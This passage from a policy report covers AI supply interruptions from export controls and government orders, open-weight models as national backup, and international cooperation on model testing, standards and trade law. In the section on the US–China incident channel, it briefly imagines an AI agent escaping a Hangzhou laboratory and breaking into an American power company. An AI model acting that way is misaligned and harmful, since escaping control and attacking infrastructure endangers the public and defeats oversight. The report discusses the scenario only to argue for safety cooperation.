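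TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the figures it works with. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, manages about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

When DeepSeek trained V3, each of its chips performed about 340 trillion operations per second. At that speed, 760 chips would perform about 2.2 × 10²² operations a day and could train another V3 in five months. They would need about two and a half years to train a model that took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, like the largest Chinese ones so far. The limit therefore allows companies to run small training jobs and serve customers, but not to train a competitive flagship model. Renting from several data centres would not help if the centres share the work, because the rule adds their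 capacity together.

The rule also covers chips already installed. Data centres that were providing this much power to Chinese companies before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the Commerce Department will decide each case separately.

According to VOA, Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected that month, was behind schedule. One source said the new restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing power abroad.

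These reports rely on unnamed sources. It is doubtful that the rule caused the whole delay at Z.ai, because it had been in force for only a week and existing data centres had almost three more months to comply. American companies' efforts to stop distillation may also have contributed to the delay. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that those efforts affect intermediate updates sooner, while the loss of rented chips affects the large training runs for new flagship models.

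The effects will also differ between developers. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres than other Chinese developers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. He expects it to be clear in 2027 whether those systems can handle long training runs. If they can, the American rule will have delayed Chinese models for a year or two and made their developers harder to pressure afterwards.

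Another part of the rule matters more to some importing countries. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need an American licence, because Washington sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted. The requirement does not apply if the buyer or user is headquartered in the United States and the parties file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Jakarta with these chips more easily than the Indonesian health ministry can.

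### What a dependent country keeps

| Decision | Hosted service | Weights already downloaded | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|
| US letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Stopped the same day | None to keep | Available if Washington allows it |
| China's draft controls | Continues | Keep working | Needs a licence, automatic for now |
| US rule on rented chips | Continues, perhaps with less capacity | Keep working | May come late |

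A hospital that used Fable on 12 June had no access to it the next morning. The order bound Anthropic and so applied wherever its model ran. Customers who used Fable through the large cloud platforms therefore lost it at the same time, and switching cloud providers would not have helped.

If Beijing stopped new releases of K3, a hospital with its own copy could keep using it as before, but problems could emerge later. If researchers found that K3 confused two drugs, Moonshot might be unable to send a corrected version, and the hospital would then have to retrain the model, filter its answers or stop using it for prescriptions. K3 would also lack information about medicines approved after its training.

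A stored model also falls behind newer ones. The American tests described earlier imply a pace of about 58 points a month. At that pace, a copy that nobody improved for a year would fall about 700 points further behind the best model, whose advantage in the odds of solving a task would grow more than fiftyfold. This would matter little for writing discharge letters but a lot for defending a network against attackers who use newer models.

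### Open weights as insurance

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), written at the University of Surrey two months after the Fable shutdown, makes the fullest argument for treating open weights as insurance. It starts from cybersecurity. Attackers already use capable models, so defenders increasingly need them too, but another government can withdraw the best ones within days.

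Building a rival model is unrealistic for almost every country. The cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass a billion dollars by 2027. Even Britain, which has strong researchers and a national AI supercomputer in Bristol, lost access to Fable along with everyone else. That supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

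Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that countries secure the ability to run models instead of the ability to train the best ones. They estimate that a national facility for government and critical services would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would run licensed or open-weight models from locally stored weights. If a foreign service stopped, the country would switch to a weaker model and keep working.

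Some compare reliance on foreign AI with reliance on foreign satellite navigation. The United States used to degrade the civilian GPS signal and kept the power to deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Open weights offer a much cheaper form of the same independence, because someone else has already paid for the training.

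They acknowledge several weaknesses in this insurance. Anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights, buyers may doubt where a model came from, and a government may withhold later versions. The US government might also restrict which Chinese models its companies and allies use, which would give it influence over both the American service and its replacement. Buyers would also need machines to run the stored model.

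Events in October and November made two of these weaknesses worse. China's draft gives Beijing a way to withhold later versions, and the American rule gives Washington a say over the chips that Indonesia or Brazil would need for a national facility. A country can delay the second problem by buying hardware in advance, but it will eventually have to replace the machines.

Their argument also has a problem. They say countries need the best models mainly for cyber defence, but that is where they found open-weight models to be the weakest substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and deciding which systems to patch first, doesn't need the best model. That seems right, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has since come closer to the best models at writing attack code. But a country that expects to face the strongest attackers would still want access to the strongest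 models, which no stored copy provides.

How much a country should spend on this insurance is unclear. The Fable shutdown is the only case of its kind, it lasted less than three weeks, and nobody seems to have added up the losses to users abroad. Sceptics can reasonably call it an aberration, since commercial pressure helped to end it. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a power once they have tried it. The November rule doesn't clearly support either side. It repealed a Biden-era control on the weights of advanced closed models, which the department had stopped enforcing, but the department can still send another letter.

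### Preparing for the next interruption

A regulator can prepare for an interruption without predicting which government will cause it. It could ask each hospital, bank and power company what would happen if its main model suddenly became unavailable. A shop can do without its chatbot, but if an outage could injure someone within a day, the regulator could require the institution to have a replacement it has already tested.

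A second supplier helps only if the same order is unlikely to stop both. In June, a hospital could have switched from Anthropic to OpenAI, because the letter named only Anthropic's models. A general American rule on hosted models would have stopped both. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, plus an open-weight model on domestic servers. For most countries, the alternative to the United States is China, but a service hosted by a Chinese company raises the problem of patients' data again. A sensible compromise for a hospital would be to use an American service daily and keep a Chinese or American open-weight model on a server that the hospital or its government controls.

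Storing the weights is the cheap part, and a health ministry could keep several models of different sizes. It should also keep:

- the licence as it stood on the day of the download
- the file hashes, so that staff can check the copy years later
- the software needed to run the model
- the results of any safety tests

The ministry also needs staff who can fix a model after its developer stops supporting it, and those staff would probably cost more than the storage.

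For many tasks, a smaller model such as GLM-5.2 would be a better backup than K3 because it needs less hardware. Summarizing a patient's visit, for example, seldom requires a larger model. A hospital that plans to rely on K3 in an emergency may have a copy of the model but not the hardware to run it.

Institutions also need to practise switching models. Instructions that work with Fable may work badly with GLM-5.2, and an agent may call the wrong tool or fill in a form differently. A hospital could run its reserve model for one day each quarter, have doctors compare its summaries with the usual ones, and record which tasks staff would have to take over. Contracts can require a supplier to give notice before it retires a model, but they cannot delay a government order that takes effect the same evening.

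These plans can conflict with a regulator's other rules. If it bans all Chinese models from hospitals, it removes most of the capable models they could switch to if American ones were shut off. If it allows only models that have passed a safety test, it has to test the reserve models in advance, because there won't be time once the main service stops.

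## Can countries share the work of supervision?

A health ministry that tests its reserve models in advance will often repeat work another country has already done. Kimi K3 is the same file in Nairobi, Jakarta and Lisbon, so ten countries that each test its hacking ability are mostly paying for the same result. How much they could save by dividing the work depends on how willing each is to rely on officials it doesn't control.

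The least demanding arrangement is for countries to agree on test methods. Each country still runs its own tests, but the results can be compared. A country can also accept another's test results. Kenya's health ministry, for example, could read a British report on the model K3 and decide for itself whether Kenyan hospitals may use it. Under full mutual recognition, countries accept each other's approvals, so Kenyan hospitals could use a model that Britain had approved without a separate Kenyan decision.

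To rely on a foreign report, a ministry has to trust the testers and know that they tested the version its hospitals will use. To accept a foreign approval, it also has to agree with the other country about how much risk is tolerable, and count on the foreign authority to keep watching the developer and pass on warnings.

### How aircraft and medical devices do it

Aviation regulators share approvals. When Boeing designs an airliner, the US Federal Aviation Administration checks the design against published requirements and certifies it. Under an agreement in force since 2011, the EU's aviation agency then reviews selected parts of that work instead of starting again. This is possible because Boeing must open its records to inspectors and get approval for later design changes.

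The trust behind this arrangement suffered after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and investigators found that the FAA had left much of the checking to Boeing. The European agency reviewed the aircraft itself and let it fly again about two months after the FAA did. Building trust with a new partner takes longer. China certified its C919 airliner in 2022, and the European agency said in 2025 that it would need another three to six years to decide whether to approve it.

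Medical regulators more often share results. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run a joint programme in which one approved auditor inspects a manufacturer's factory and quality controls, and all five regulators can use the report. Each still decides for itself whether to allow the device. Such arrangements also depend on politics. In 2021 the EU stopped recognising Swiss approvals for new medical devices after wider talks with Switzerland collapsed, so Swiss manufacturers needed authorised representatives in the EU.

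| Condition | Aircraft and medical devices | AI models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed measurements | Detailed requirements, refined over decades | First joint guidance on test methods, July 2026 |
| A fixed product | Important changes need approval | True of published weights; a hosted model can change overnight |
| Access to the maker | Inspectors visit factories and read records | Mostly voluntary, and rare for Chinese developers |
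| Trust between inspectors | Regulators check one another's work | Some among allies, little between the United States and China |
| An approval to recognise | Yes | Hardly any |

Few governments approve general-purpose models, so other countries have few approvals to recognise. China is the main exception, but its officials check partly for political content, and a democracy could hardly accept their approval as proof of safety. Sharing test results is more realistic, especially for open-weight models. A file hash can prove that two countries have the same weights, and a ministry that doubts a foreign report can repeat some of its tests.

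### The network of government institutes

The main group working on common methods is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was founded in 2024 and is coordinated by the United Kingdom. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when it changed its name and mandate to focus on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

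The network has run three joint tests. In the first, in November 2024, institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in set-up changed the scores. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). It covered ten languages, including Swahili and Malay, and found that safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. Few countries could have done this alone, because native speakers of each language had to check the translations and answers.

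The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). AISI does not list the American institute among the participants, although the United States remains a member and later tested Kimi K3 jointly with Britain.

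In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, written mainly for independent evaluators. It covers how to choose benchmarks, how to get a model's best performance and how to keep scores comparable. Scores depend heavily on the test settings. When Britain and the United States tested K3 on a simulated network attack, for example, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. A country that allowed a tenth as many would probably have recorded a lower score for the same model.

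Members still disagree about how much to publish. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should disclose as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but withhold dangerous test material and details of successful jailbreaks. A ministry outside the network therefore has to accept some results without seeing the evidence.

Sharing supervision requires countries to trust that each other's testing institutes are independent. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reports that by early November the American centre, CAISI, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. A country that had relied on CAISI to test each new Chinese model would have had to find another tester at short notice. Members of the institutes' network have no obligation to test a particular model or share their findings.

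### International technical standards

Standards bodies have one advantage over the network, which is that China takes part. Chinese and American experts both sit on the AI committee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, including how to assign responsibility, assess risks and correct mistakes. An outside auditor can certify that a company follows it.

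This resembles the audit of a medical manufacturer's quality controls, and regulators could share such audits in the same way. But a certificate covers the company's procedures, not the model, so a developer could follow the standard and still publish a model that helps criminals write exploits. New standards also typically take about three years to write, while developers replace their leading models every few months.

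In Europe, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing technical standards to support the AI Act. Once the EU has formally adopted the final versions, a company that follows them is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025. Its work mostly concerns high-risk systems such as recruitment tools, while the voluntary Code of Practice serves a similar purpose for general-purpose models.

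Homeland Security News Wire reports that China's standards body has also begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models, and that the planning ministry has linked open-source sharing to compliance systems. If the final rules required developers to name the base model and publish safety results, a regulator in Brazil would get information that it can't force Moonshot to provide. The rules could also include political requirements that a foreign regulator would have no use for.

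### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has founded an intergovernmental body for AI, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. China and 28 other countries signed the agreement creating it on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that promotes cooperation and global governance. The founding signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as well as Russia, Brazil and Cuba, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, and the total had reached 38 by November.

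Part of the appeal for these governments may be having a say from the start. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 AI treaty, none of them from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Kenya is the only one of WAICO's first 29 signatories that also belongs to the network of institutes, judging by the list in 360.ru's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ*.

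The organisation's published tasks are mostly about development. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) lists exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies and running joint research and education projects. Kazakhstan's government adds common approaches to standards and safety, for civilian uses only, according to Mail.ru's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*. Neither description mentions a power to inspect a model, demand records from a developer or order a recall.

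China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps the official copy of the agreement. Its legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to ratify it, according to Yicai's report on the foreign ministry's briefing. Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but this is probably the date of Russia's resolution approving it.

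Homeland Security News Wire describes WAICO as a way to spread Chinese models abroad, and warns that it could also be used to ration them. The draft export licences give China a means of doing so. But WAICO could also help its members supervise the leading open-weight models in a way the institutes' network can't, because its host government can compel their developers to cooperate. If Indonesia wanted Moonshot's test records before buying K3 for its hospitals, it could ask China to release them through WAICO. If China refused, Indonesia would at least learn how much supervision WAICO would support.

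### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China, the two countries that make the leading models, have also talked to each other directly. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks.

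At their Washington summit in September, the United States and China established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same, except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither text specifies what counts as an incident, how quickly one side must warn the other, or whether the two countries will tell anyone else.

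Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. A Chinese scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. If an agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and broke into an American power company, a quick call could make clear what had happened and help engineers stop the agent.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the details of the channel were still unsettled when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and that Trump declared that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation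 of AI. The next day, Bessent announced one result, an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That agreement covers warfare and does not help a regulator of hospitals or banks.

The dialogue may work better if it stays narrow. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends modest technical exchanges on subjects such as cybersecurity and reliability. It would leave out export controls and open-source policy, the subjects most likely to end the talks. But the talks would then not cover what a developer should check before it publishes weights that nobody can withdraw, which is the question that matters most to importing countries.

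### What Chinese developers have promised

Some Chinese developers have joined international safety commitments. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks describing which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below that level. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't do so. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, was the only Chinese company among them, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. None of the three published a framework by the February 2025 deadline. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, did, so a developer's home state alone doesn't determine whether it follows through.

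Z.ai staff have since helped write the risk-management framework for open-weight models by Tse and colleagues, and the company gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3. These steps are in the spirit of the Seoul promise, but the framework is a research paper and does not commit Z.ai to withhold a dangerous model.

More Chinese companies have signed a domestic pledge. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect data and be more open about their models' limits. The pledge shares much with the Seoul text but has no equally clear promise to stop if a risk becomes intolerable.

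Outside reviewers rate Chinese developers poorly. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on their safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got C+ and Google DeepMind got C, while the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got D and Alibaba got D−. The American companies xAI and Meta also got D, so the widest gap is between the three leading American developers and everyone else.

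The grades depend heavily on what companies publish. The institute has acknowledged that publishing voluntary safety policies is less customary in China, where companies rely more on government rules. A low grade may therefore mean that DeepSeek tests little or that it tests but doesn't publish the results. The effect on a foreign regulator is similar, because it can't accept test results it never sees.

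### What trade law allows

A country that sets its own standards also has to consider its trade agreements. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to treat imported products no less favourably than similar domestic ones, and to avoid rules that restrict trade more than is necessary for a legitimate aim. Members should base their rules on international standards where suitable ones exist. They should also accept foreign test results where possible, if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are as good as their own.

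Brazil could fairly easily defend a rule that every model used in its hospitals must pass the same test on drug doses, since the test would protect patients and apply to American, Chinese and Brazilian models alike. It would find a ban on all Chinese models in shops much harder to defend, because it could protect shoppers in less restrictive ways.

But the agreement covers goods, and it is unclear whether downloaded weights are goods. Access to a hosted model looks more like a service. WTO rules on services require a country to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones only in sectors where it has promised to do so, and countries made most of those promises in the 1990s. Governments have more freedom over their own purchases. The WTO's procurement agreement binds only the members that joined it. China has not joined, so it could not easily use these rules to challenge Australia's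 removal of DeepSeek from government systems.

A government can also invoke national security. The main WTO agreement on goods lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that judges can check whether such an emergency exists. The United States insists that each country decides this for itself. A losing government can block even a clear ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeal court has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019.

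Newer trade agreements can be more restrictive. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars the three governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling software, though regulators may still request it for a specific investigation. A Canadian rule requiring every American developer to hand over its training code before release could break the agreement, while a request made to investigate an accident probably would not. It is unsettled whether "source code" includes model weights.

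### Threats of retaliation

Political pressure can limit standards that trade law would allow. When the EU announced an 890 million euro fine on Google in July 2026 under its digital competition law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. In December 2025, the US trade representative's office had already named Mistral, Europe's leading model developer, among the European companies that could face restrictions in response to EU digital rules.

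Smaller countries are less able to resist American pressure. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Rules that governments never propose because they expect such a reaction are much harder to count.

This pressure comes mainly from Washington and protects American companies, so it could push governments towards rules that bind only Chinese developers. Such rules would be less risky politically but would do less for safety, since hospitals would still be using untested American models.

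### Would small countries gain by acting together?

The usual argument for pooling markets is that it gives countries more bargaining power. Suppose a developer earns $1 million a year from its API in each of ten small countries, and that providing test records, an audit and a local representative costs it $3 million a year. If only one country requires these, the developer saves money by leaving. If all ten require them and accept the same audit and representative, the developer would lose $10 million a year by leaving, so it has good reason to comply.

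The best objection is that joint pressure only works on developers with revenue to lose. If a developer publishes weights and earns nothing from downloads, ten countries have no more to withhold than one. Even where there is revenue, the EU, the largest pool available, has struggled. Schwab and colleagues summarise the argument of the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who points to repeated delays in applying the AI Act and says that enforcing it against leading developers is politically fragile. He argues that countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use models.

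Pools are also easy to divide. Washington could offer lower tariffs to one member in exchange for dropping the common rule, and Beijing could offer cheap computing power to another. However, Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice may end up following it everywhere, because the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself.

Leicht is probably right about free weights, but his objection applies to only part of what countries could pool. Sharing test results saves money even if no developer cooperates. If ten countries each planned to test the same 12 models, they would run 120 evaluations. If one country led the testing of each model and another repeated the work as a check, they would need 24.

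They could also set common requirements for hosts and product makers, which do have revenue to lose. A cloud company that wants to sell K3 to hospitals in all ten countries could pay for one evaluation and use the report in each. The countries would still have to agree on the tests, but each could make its own decision, so Kenya could reject a model that Malaysia accepts. The countries could record each result under the hash of the file tested, along with the settings and the language, and add local tests where drugs or diseases differ.
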